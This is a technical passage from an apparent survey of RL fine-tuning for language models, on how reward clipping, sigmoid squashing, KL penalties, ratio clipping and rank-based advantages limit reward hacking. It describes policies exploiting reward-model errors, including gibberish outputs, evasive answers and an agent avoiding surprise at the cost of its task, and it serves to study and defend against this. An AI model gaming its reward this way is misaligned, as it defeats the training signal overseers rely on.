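Even the intended penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are extreme enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the error causes the heavy tail and true utility is light-tailed, such policies may be no more useful than the reference model.

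The proof uses a policy that makes huge errors slightly more common. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². A policy that raises the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand gains at least 1 point of expected reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats. If it instead targets errors above a million, it can gain as much with a divergence of 0.000013 nats. If the probability were e^(−x), the divergence needed for the same gain would approach 1 nat as the threshold rose, so the penalty would still restrain the policy.

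Dividing by a fixed number leaves a heavy tail heavy, so the theorem still holds for Dr. GRPO and for a constant divisor. Kwa and colleagues note that it does not hold when the reward is bounded, but that applying a bounded function to the *expected* reward does not help. GRPO avoids the problem because it bounds the advantage of each response, which cannot exceed √(G − 1) in a group of G.

Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far an average can move for a given KL divergence, shows how much protection this gives. While the comparison responses come from a frozen policy, raising the expected advantage by Δ above the reference model's requires a divergence of at least

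Δ² / ( 2(G − 1) ).

For Δ = 1, this is 0.071 nats with groups of 8, 0.008 nats with groups of 64, and 0.0005 nats with a divisor computed over a batch of 1,024 responses.

The bound rules out gains from very rare and very large errors, but not reward hacking. How high an exploit scores has little effect under GRPO, so the policy gains by producing the exploit more often. A normal KL penalty discourages this, but often too weakly. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million responses and β = 0.05, exponential reweighting with GRPO's division gives the exploit odds of at least 10^(−6) × e^40, or about 200 billion to one.

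Current reward models may not produce heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the 7-billion-parameter reward model Starling, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points.

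For light-tailed errors, they prove that the true utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The proof assumes that utility is unbounded and that the errors are independent of it, though they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent. For example, a reward model that overrates padding makes larger errors on worse responses, and a policy can exploit those errors even when no scores are extreme.

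## Clipping and squashing the reward

A trainer can also limit the scores before computing advantages. A bounded score rules out the heavy-tailed errors that can make a KL penalty ineffective, and it can stop one exploit from outscoring the honest responses by an arbitrary margin. The table applies six transforms to the example group, where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function. The running mean μ = 1.0 and standard deviation s = 0.2 come from earlier honest responses. The reference score is 1.2 for the log-sigmoid and 1.0 for the sigmoid. The last column divides the exploit's lead over the best honest response by the gap between the best and worst honest responses.

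| Transform | Formula | Exploit | Best honest | Worst honest | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | 6.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 7.8 |
| Running standardization | (r − μ)/s | 25 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 7.8 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − r_min)/(r_max − r_min) | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Fixed ceiling | min(r, 2.0) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Running clip | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
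| Log-sigmoid | log S(r − r_ref) | −0.01 | −0.64 | −0.97 | 1.9 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | S(r − r_ref) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.8 |

Running standardization and min-max scaling only shift and rescale the scores, so they don't change the exploit's relative lead. The other four methods are nonlinear and reduce that lead.

### Scores as preference probabilities

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores d higher than another is preferred with probability S(d), where S is the logistic function. Adding the same amount to every response's score on a prompt changes none of these probabilities. A score of 2.0 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and poor on another, so a nonlinear transform needs a reference point for each prompt.

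Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid from this fact. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, which happens with probability S(r − r_ref). Their target policy reweights the starting policy π_ref by this probability:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × P(y is good)^(1/β).

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty reweights π_ref by exp(u/β), so it reaches this target if u is the log of the probability, log S(r − r_ref).

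Far below the reference, log S(x) is almost equal to x, so the score differences between bad responses are almost unchanged. Above the reference, it levels off at zero. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10, although a reward model can hardly distinguish such responses. Training on log S(x) multiplies those odds by 1.01.

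To test the transform, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 model against two 220-million-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt, and for harmlessness it was a canned refusal. At every KL distance, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 judge. Policies trained on raw scores also more often took the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the small ones, so it could share some of their errors, but the PaLM 2 judge was not trained on that data.

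Neither half of the transform improved the results on its own. Subtracting the reference changed nothing, as expected, because the reference is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw scores.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), samples M responses from the starting model and averages over them:

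reward = (1/M) Σ S(r − r_ref,m).

PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new response to a reference response from the starting model. The starting model stays fixed, so under plain centring PAR's effective objective is also fixed and equals the expected value of this estimated win rate.

The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, in discussing reward model training, that maximizing an expected probability differs from maximizing an expected log-probability. PAR and the log-sigmoid differ in the same way, and the difference matters most for bad responses. Raising a response's score from five points below the reference to four points below adds 0.99 to the reward under the log-sigmoid but only 0.01 under PAR's sigmoid. If very low scores mark harmful responses, the sigmoid gives nearly the same reward to responses that differ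 in how harmful they are.

### The PAR comparison

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that is bounded and that rises quickly at first, then levels off. They chose that shape because they consider low scores safer to optimize than high ones. A sigmoid centred on the reference meets both requirements because it is bounded and its slope is steepest where training begins.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model was the same size and agreed with the dataset's preferences on about 70% of test pairs. After each policy had trained for one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared its answers with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The win rates in the table are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench is a second benchmark, scored from 0 to 10.

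| Reward | Win rate (%) | Mean length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardization | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Running clip | 0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policies with win rates near zero were broken. One policy trained on raw scores produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms when asked for slides on chip design in aerospace. Another, asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, praised the Caribbean at length and gave no prices.

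Of three defences that change the reward model instead of its scores, averaging the weights of five reward models gave a win rate of 60.7%. The other two, a reward model with a separate output for length and one with a regularized training loss, both ended at 0%.

In a second pass through the data, win rates fell for min-max scaling and weight averaging but stayed high for PAR. One reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten. An uncentred sigmoid, S(r), did substantially worse, which agrees with the ablation by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues.

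The comparison measures how far each run had deteriorated by a fixed point, not how good its best checkpoint was. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does little for peak performance. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, which gives a trainer more time to notice the reward levelling off and stop training.

All the methods also used the same KL coefficient, 0.005, which puts the log-sigmoid at a disadvantage. When scores have a standard deviation of 1, a typical response at the start of training is about one point below the 85th percentile, and the log-sigmoid's slope at that response's score is 0.74. The slope of PAR's sigmoid is at most 0.25, so the same penalty is about three times as strong relative to PAR's reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made a fairer comparison by sweeping the KL coefficient and comparing policies at equal KL distances.

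### Why a moving bound can fail

In the PAR study, capping the reward at a fixed value, for example with min(r, 5.0), also reduced reward hacking. Lower caps led to a lower proxy reward and a higher win rate. The running clip also caps the reward, at first much more strictly, but the policy trained with it ended with a win rate of 0%.

A likely reason is that its limit rises with the policy's scores. Suppose every honest response scores 1.0, the exploit scores 6.0, and the running statistics keep up with the policy. If 1% of responses are exploits, the upper limit μ + s is 1.5, so the exploit leads by only half a point after clipping. The limit rises to 3.3 when 12.5% are exploits and to 6.0 when 50% are, and from then on the clip no longer lowers the exploit's score. The limit therefore loosens as the exploit it was meant to contain becomes more common, and a worse exploit that scores 10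 would start the process again. Under a fixed ceiling of 2.0, the exploit's lead stays at 1.0 throughout, and a policy whose responses all score above 2.0 gains nothing by raising their scores further.

Running standardization does not bound the reward. It is more puzzling that it fails while min-max scaling succeeds, because both are linear. The KL penalty may explain the difference. Fu and colleagues' version of PPO transforms the score, adds the KL penalty, and then standardizes the advantages over the batch. Standardizing removes the overall scale, so training depends on the size of the transformed reward relative to the penalty. In raw score units, dividing the score by s turns a KL coefficient of 0.005 into 0.005 × s, and min-max scaling turns it into 0.005 × (r_max − r_min).

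The range of a set of scores is usually several times its standard deviation, and a running range never narrows. If the scores had a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 20, the corresponding KL coefficients would be 0.01 and 0.1. In Fu and colleagues' runs on raw scores, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Min-max scaling may therefore have worked mainly by strengthening the KL penalty.

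PAR also strengthens the penalty, increasingly so as the score rises. The marginal coefficient is 0.005 divided by the slope of the sigmoid, which gives 0.02 at the reference and 0.75 five points above it. This discourages a policy from further raising the score of an exploit that already scores highly, but it does little to stop the policy from adopting one. Moving from the middle honest response to the exploit still gains 0.49, enough to offset 99 nats of divergence.

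### Runs with and without a critic

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit to its effect on PPO's value model, or critic. The critic minimizes a squared error, so extreme scores make it harder to train, and its errors pass into the advantages. They prove that the variance of the discounted return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² when every reward lies between −1 and 1. This bound is a million at their discount factor γ of 0.999, so it guarantees little. More simply, a score between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. In the example group, the sigmoid reduces the variance from 2.77 to 0.03.

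A test of the idea compared raw scores with PAR under three algorithms, using four base models and a dataset of conversations with a helpful assistant. A2C (advantage actor-critic), an older method, has a critic like PPO but does not clip the probability ratio. GRPO has no critic. Win rates were measured against the starting model, with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
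| Gemma2-2B | raw declines, PAR improves steadily | raw drops to 0.40, PAR stays near 0.74 | both stable |
| Gemma2-9B | raw drops to 0, PAR stable | raw drops to 0, PAR avoids the collapse | both decline slightly late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | raw collapses, PAR stays above 0.6 | both stable | raw falls from 0.68 to 0.52, PAR ends near 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | both improve | both stable | raw ends at 0.84, PAR at 0.81 |

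The collapses happened only with a critic, which supports the explanation. In several of them the proxy reward itself crashed, so these were optimization failures that followed a period of reward hacking. PAR mattered less under GRPO. It reduced the decline on Llama but did not prevent it, and on Qwen, training on raw scores worked slightly better than PAR.

But critic stability cannot be the whole explanation. Llama exploited its reward under GRPO, which has no critic, and PAR still helped. Running standardization also gives the critic targets of moderate size, yet it failed completely under PPO. The GRPO and PPO setups also differed in other ways, such as the policy's learning rate, which on Llama was ten times as high under GRPO.

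A second possible explanation is that GRPO standardizes rewards within each group. These runs probably used groups of five, the size given in the study's GRPO settings, so no advantage could exceed 2, however high the score. GRPO on raw scores therefore already has the bound that PAR adds to PPO. GRPO also keeps the KL penalty outside the advantage and rescales rewards to unit variance, so squashing no longer strengthens the penalty.

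### Standardizing after squashing

The table shows the effect of squashing the scores in the example group before computing advantages, with and without dividing by the standard deviation. The last column compares the exploit's advantage with that of the best response in a group of only the seven honest responses.

| Reward | Division by σ | Exploit | Best honest | Worst honest | Exploit relative to a clean group |
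|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | no | +4.38 | −0.33 | −0.93 | 14.6 |
| Ceiling of 2.0 | no | +0.88 | +0.18 | −0.43 | 2.9 |
| Sigmoid | no | +0.43 | +0.01 | −0.14 | 5.8 |
| Raw | yes | +2.63 | −0.20 | −0.56 | 1.75 |
| Ceiling of 2.0 | yes | +2.30 | +0.46 | −1.12 | 1.54 |
| Sigmoid | yes | +2.54 | +0.08 | −0.80 | 1.70 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the sigmoid cuts the exploit's advantage to a tenth. The division brings it back to 2.54, almost the 2.63 it would have without squashing. But squashing still changes the proportions within the group. The gap between the best and worst honest responses grows from 0.36 to 0.88 with the sigmoid and 1.58 with the ceiling, and the best honest response gets a positive advantage. Under GRPO, squashing mostly helps the trainer distinguish between honest responses and barely weakens the push towards the exploit.

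Reversing the order loses even that. If the trainer standardizes first and then caps every advantage at 1, the exploit gets +1, but the honest responses keep their advantages of −0.20 to −0.56.

Standardization also undoes the sigmoid's flattening, which is meant to weaken training at high scores. Suppose a policy produces only exploits, and seven of them score from 5.7 to 6.3. With a reference of 1.0, the sigmoid compresses these scores to between 0.991 and 0.995. GRPO then stretches them to advantages between −1.62 and +1.38, close to the ±1.5 that raw scores would give, so training still pushes the policy strongly towards the highest-scoring exploit. Clipping at a fixed ceiling of 2.0 avoids this, because all seven scores become equal and every advantage is zero.

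When rewards are only right or wrong, standardization cancels any increasing transform, even a sigmoid, because with two possible scores every such transform amounts to a shift and a stretch. With graded scores, standardization removes only shifts and stretches, so it alters a curved transform without cancelling it. Matrenok and colleagues multiply each prompt's rewards by a factor that favours hard prompts. They prove that GRPO discards this factor, since multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the z-scores unchanged. They recommend applying the factor to the advantages after standardization, or not dividing by the standard deviation.

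This makes mathematics problems a useful control for an independent test of PAR under GRPO. *GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) includes PAR among the baselines for its method, which replaces responses whose internal representations are inconsistent with those of the rest of the batch. An AI judge scored the dialogue results from 0 to 1, and the mathematics results are average accuracies.

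| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Dialogue, Qwen3-4B | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 55.0% |

PAR cannot change the advantages on the mathematics task, so those differences of up to half a point are presumably noise between runs. On dialogue, where a reward model gave graded scores, the gains are small but appear in both models.

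Zhou and colleagues also corrupted some of the dialogue rewards, giving below-average responses the highest score in their group and above-average ones the lowest. PAR ended with a slightly lower proxy reward than plain GRPO when 5% of rewards were corrupted, and a slightly higher one when 10% were. Bounding the reward does not protect against these errors, because the false scores stay within the normal range.

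*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a bounded reward can still do great damage after standardization. Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The model earned 10 points for success, plus an extra reward for predicting what it would observe next. These prediction rewards totaled at most 0.1 per attempt.

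In many groups no attempt succeeded, so only the small terms varied, and dividing by the standard deviation cancelled their coefficient, λ. Wang's implementation pooled the rewards from every step of every attempt, about 200 values, so the advantages could be as large as 14. In practice they reached 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division. The policy learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Its predictions became perfect, but its success rate fell to about 1%. A model trained without the prediction reward reached 49.5%.

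Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 changed neither the size of the advantages nor the outcome. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to 51.6%. Each result comes from a single run, but the contrast is far larger than the noise. The experiment added a bounded term to the reward rather than squashing a reward model's score, so it tests the order of operations and not PAR itself.

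None of these studies combines PAR with centring alone, which would be the natural test. The A2C runs come closest, because A2C does not standardize its advantages. PAR's benefit in those runs was large on both Gemma models, but A2C's critic makes the cause uncertain.

### What a ceiling costs

Clipping the reward at a fixed ceiling gives every answer that scores above it the same reward. With a ceiling of 2.0, an honest answer that deserves 2.5 gets the same reward as the exploit that scores 6.0, so training no longer favours either over the other. This does little harm if nearly every score above the ceiling is an error. But if the policy can produce honest answers that good, clipping prevents it from learning to prefer them to answers that only just reach the ceiling.

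A lower ceiling reduces the exploit's advantage but also hides more of the differences in quality among honest responses. Under GRPO, a ceiling of 1.3 gives the exploit and the best honest response the same advantage, +1.24. A ceiling of 1.0 gives +0.69 to the exploit and each of the top four honest responses. Neither a ceiling nor any other increasing transform can give the exploit a lower advantage than the best honest response, because such transforms never reverse the order of two scores.

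The best height for the ceiling therefore depends on where the reward model stops being informative. Fu and colleagues compared the model's predicted preference for a policy's responses over the reference with the win rate according to DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, or 1.4 points above the reference, and then diverged. PAR's sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope at that point, so it continues to reward gains that the win rate does not reflect. A ceiling at 1.4 points above the reference would remove the reward for those gains, although the right value would differ for another reward model.

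The sigmoid gradually shrinks the differences between high rewards, whereas clipping removes them abruptly at the bound. The first point above the reference is worth 0.23 and the sixth is worth 0.004. If a long run improves the policy until typical answers score three points above the starting model's, the slope is less than a fifth of what it was at the beginning, and further improvements add little to the reward. A trainer could then draw new references from the improved policy, but the bound would move with the policy, as it does in the running clip.

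## Clipping the probability ratio

A reward ceiling limits the scores before the trainer computes advantages. PPO and GRPO also limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. This second limit doesn't change the advantages, but after enough gradient steps on the same batch, it can erase the effect of their different sizes on how far the policy moves.

### The clipped loss

When a trainer takes several gradient steps on one batch, PPO and GRPO track how far the policy has moved with a probability ratio for each token:

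ρ = (probability under the current policy) / (probability under the policy that sampled it).

For a token in a response with advantage A, the trainer maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" moves any ratio outside the band to the nearest edge. A common choice is ε = 0.2.

Outside the band, the clipped term is constant, so a token contributes a gradient only when the minimum selects the unclipped term. If A = 1 and ρ = 1.5, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is the clipped term, so the token contributes no gradient. If A = −1 and ρ = 1.5, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the token does contribute a gradient.

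| Advantage | Ratio | Gradient | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | below 1 + ε | A∇ρ | becomes likelier |
| Positive | above 1 + ε | 0 | none |
| Negative | above 1 − ε | A∇ρ | becomes less likely |
| Negative | below 1 − ε | 0 | none |

The limit therefore applies only when a token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage pushes it. A token with a negative advantage can still become more likely, because the same weights also produce responses that training reinforces, and the limit doesn't apply in that case. Since ∇ρ = ρ∇log π, the downward push grows with the ratio, so at ρ = 3 it is three times as strong as at ρ = 1. Li, Tian and colleagues point out that a sudden jump in the ratio can therefore enlarge an update when the advantage is negative.

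On the first gradient step on each batch, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. Taking only one step per batch, as Gao, Shi and colleagues did in their main experiments, gives the plain policy gradient.

### From sizes to signs

Suppose, for simplicity, that each response is a single token whose probability moves independently of the others. A trainer repeatedly updates on the example group, and each step changes a response's log-probability by 0.01 times its GRPO advantage until its ratio reaches the edge of the band.

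| Response | Advantage | Ratio after 5 steps | After 40 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | +2.63 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Best honest | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Middle honest | −0.38 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Worst honest | −0.56 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

After 5 steps, the changes are still roughly proportional to the advantages, but after 120 steps they depend only on the advantages' signs. Dr. GRPO's advantages for this group are 1.66 times as large, so it would reach the same final ratios sooner. Dividing by the standard deviation would then no longer affect the result.

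Centring matters more in this limit because it determines the sign of each advantage. With the group mean as the centre, training pushes all seven honest responses down by the same factor. With the median instead, the responses that scored 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 rise by 20%, the same as the exploit. Here the edge of the clipping band limits the exploit's lead, which the median could not do in a single unclipped step.

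Signs alone also change the effective objective for right-or-wrong rewards. In a mixed group every right answer gets +1 and every wrong one −1, and a unanimous group gets zeros. The finite-group formula then gives the multiplier

f(p) = 2 − p^(G−1) − (1 − p)^(G−1).

In groups of eight, a gain in success rate near 0% or 100% counts about half as much as a gain at 50%, rather than 1.4 times as much, as in ordinary GRPO. In large groups, the weight is nearly constant, so the objective is close to the plain success rate.

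Most runs probably stay far from this limit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) reports that GRPO usually clips fewer than 1% of tokens, and that the share never exceeded 0.2% in the paper's runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Trainers also often split a batch into smaller parts and use each response only once. The advantages then keep most of their relative sizes.

### How long an exploit takes

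Suppose an exploit depends on one token, such as the first word of a canned answer, and that token starts with a probability of 1%. If every batch contains the exploit and each batch's update stops exactly at the limit of 1.2, the token's probability after n batches is 0.01 × 1.2ⁿ. It passes 50% after 22 batches, no matter how high the reward model scores the exploit.

Fewer than 22 batches can be enough. Clipping removes the token's gradient once its probability ratio passes the edge of the clipping range, but it does not pull the ratio back. One large step can therefore overshoot the edge, and gradients from similar responses can move the ratio further.

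Clipping therefore delays the exploit but doesn't remove the incentive for it, because at the start of each new batch the ratio returns to 1 and the exploit's advantage is still positive. Clipping also doesn't change the policy that training settles on, because once the policy stops changing, every ratio is 1 and the limit is inactive. Gao, Shi and colleagues checked this in simulations with up to eight passes over each batch. The clipped runs ended within 0.074 of the predicted policies, measured as the sum of absolute differences in probability. By the same measure, the policies predicted for GRPO and for their corrected method were 0.50 to 1.10 apart. The delay is useful mainly if someone is measuring true quality and can stop the run.

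### Limits per token and per sequence

A limit on each token's ratio gives much less protection against longer exploits, because the ratios multiply. Suppose the exploit consists of 22 tokens, each with a probability of 81%, so the whole text has a probability of 1%. If one batch raises every token to its limit, each reaches 97%, and the exploit's probability rises to 55%. The single-token exploit needed 22 batches to reach 55%.

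GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its T token ratios:

q = exp( (1/T) Σ log ρₜ ).

The response's total probability ratio is q^T, so this doesn't by itself bound the total probability more tightly. Keeping a 100-token response from becoming more than 1.2 times as likely would require limiting q to 1.0018.

Per-token clipping discards individual tokens, while GSPO keeps or discards the whole response. If a 100-token response has a positive advantage, and one token's ratio has risen to 5 while the others are still 1, a per-token limit of 1.2 removes that token from the gradient and keeps the other 99. Under GSPO, q is only 1.016, so the same limit keeps all 100 tokens, including the one that has already moved too far. If 20 tokens have a ratio of 3 instead, q is 1.25, and GSPO drops the entire response, including the 80 tokens that haven't moved. RoVR-GSPO replaces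 the average of the log-ratios with a robust average to reduce the influence of such groups of tokens with large ratios.

### Random rewards and the clipping bias

Clipping may also favour some behaviours regardless of the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points with correct rewards.

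Without clipping, random rewards give an expected update of zero, because the advantage is independent of the response and has a mean of zero. Clipping changes this only when the probability ratio ρ is outside the band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Let μ be the probability of a positive advantage times its average size. Above 1 + ε, clipping discards the positive advantages and keeps the negative ones, so the expected update is −μ∇ρ. Below 1 − ε, it keeps only the positive ones, so the expected update is +μ∇ρ.

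This bias pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't cross its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so the bias can only push it up, after it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses its upper limit at 0.024, so the bias can push it down after a gain of only 0.004. Shao, Li and colleagues argue that over many batches this difference concentrates the policy on outputs that were already likely.

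For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such preference is to reason in Python code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Llama and OLMo2 models lacked an effective habit of this kind, and random rewards generally improved their performance little or made it worse.

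Shao, Li and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. One deleted it from the loss, and the other two changed the batch size so that each batch was used for only one gradient step. Without clipping, accuracy did not improve reliably, and the average probability of the sampled tokens stayed roughly constant instead of rising as it did with clipping. However, some runs with clipping deleted from the loss improved substantially, depending on the random seed, and the batch size changes also cut the number of gradient steps to an eighth. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* called the mechanism a conjecture, while the 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation.

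Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between a few options with no language model. GRPO drifted towards options that were more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. In their language-model experiments with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under a method with a leave-one-out baseline, but PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably.

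Chen and colleagues dispute that the bias explains the gains on Qwen. Using the same main settings, they found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the unclipped part averages to zero. The total effect of random updates grows with the square root of the number of steps, while that of a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a bias one-seventeenth as large would have an equal effect after about 300 steps.

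In their account, clipping makes the policy more deterministic and prevents unstable steps. A distilled Llama model trained without clipping improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed around step 150 when its gradients exploded. They suggest that stronger models benefit from random rewards because fewer of their wrong answers receive a reward by chance. But by their formula, random labels on average remove all of the advantage that correct rewards would give right answers. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

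Other researchers doubt that the gains reflect better reasoning. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, trace them to memorized answers: under spurious rewards, the model's predictions of the answer became more confident while its predictions of the question's text got worse. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization* found that only accurate rewards produced steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the starting scores in such studies, arguing that training should at least beat ordinary prompting with a few examples. Shao, Li and colleagues' own results lend some support to this objection, since making the model begin with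 "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Memorization cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained such gains on synthetic arithmetic. They also trained two checkpoints of one OLMo-2 model on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the model being trained. Average changes across 12 later checkpoints ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

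The cause of the Qwen gains is therefore unsettled, and *Checking the Checkers* also calls the question open. Many comparisons of normalization methods use Qwen models on mathematics, so the dispute affects how much weight to give them. If noise alone can add 20 points, a gain of 2 or 3 points from a new advantage formula may reflect how strongly the formula amplifies a behavior the model already had. A run with random rewards, or a second model family, would help rule out this explanation.

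### Changing the limits

The asymmetry that holds back rare tokens also makes good answers slower to discover. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, therefore raises only the upper limit, a change called Clip-Higher. With an upper limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2, the one-token example reaches 50% in 16 batches instead of 22. Rare correct solutions and rare exploits both spread faster, because whether the limit applies depends only on the ratio and the sign of the advantage. The change is therefore safer with a reliable verifier than with a reward model that has exploitable errors.

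In image models, the upper limit can fail without anyone changing it. These models build a picture in many denoising steps, and Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, describe how trainers add Gaussian noise to each step so that it has a probability. Suppose an update shifts the mean of one step by δ noise standard deviations. If the sampled value lay z standard deviations from the old mean, in the direction of the shift, then

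log ρ = δz − δ²/2.

z averages zero over many samples, so the log-ratio averages −δ²/2. If the trainer averages the log-ratio over the thousands of values in an image, the random terms nearly cancel and most ratios end up below 1. Images with positive advantages then rarely reach the upper limit, so clipping rarely limits the updates that make them more likely. The shift also depends on the noise level, so the same clipping range restricts updates more at some denoising steps than at others.

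*GRPO-Guard* (2025) links this failure to over-optimization. The proxy reward kept rising while image quality and agreement with the prompt got worse. To fix this, *GRPO-Guard* normalizes the log-ratios at each denoising step, giving them a common centre and scale so that the upper limit can take effect again.

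## Ranks in place of scores in language-model training

After enough gradient steps on one batch, clipping the probability ratio removes the effect of the advantages' sizes, leaving only their signs. A trainer who doesn't trust the sizes can discard them earlier by replacing each reward with its rank in the group.

### Why the order may be more reliable

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models learn from comparisons, so they are better at telling which of two responses people prefer than at measuring how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, this is true when the gap between the scores is large. If people preferred the response that scores d higher, the loss for that pair is log(1 + e^(−d)). At d = 5 the loss is already below 0.007, so widening the gap further barely reduces it. The training data therefore hardly determine whether an exploit should score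 6 or 60.

When two scores are almost equal, the small gap between them indicates that the responses are about equally good, and their order carries almost no useful information. Replacing scores with ranks therefore discards useful information about small gaps as well as unreliable information about large ones.

### GOPO on the example group

GOPO, short for group ordinal policy optimization, keeps GRPO's loss and changes only the advantage. The response with rank k, where k = 1 is the best, gets

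A = 2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1).

The best response gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. These values are the linear centred ranks used in evolution strategies, multiplied by 2, so each training step raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself.

| Score | GRPO | GOPO |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (exploit) | +2.63 | +2.00 |
| 1.3 | −0.20 | +1.43 |
| 1.2 | −0.26 | +0.86 |
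| 1.1 | −0.32 | +0.29 |
| 1.0 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.44 | −0.86 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −1.43 |
| 0.7 | −0.56 | −2.00 |

Switching from GRPO to GOPO widens the gap between the best and worst honest responses from 0.36 to 3.43 and gives the three best honest responses positive advantages. The exploit's advantage falls only from 2.63 to 2.00, but the difference is greater in larger groups. A lone exploit among 64 responses could get an advantage of 7.94 under GRPO but only 2 under GOPO.

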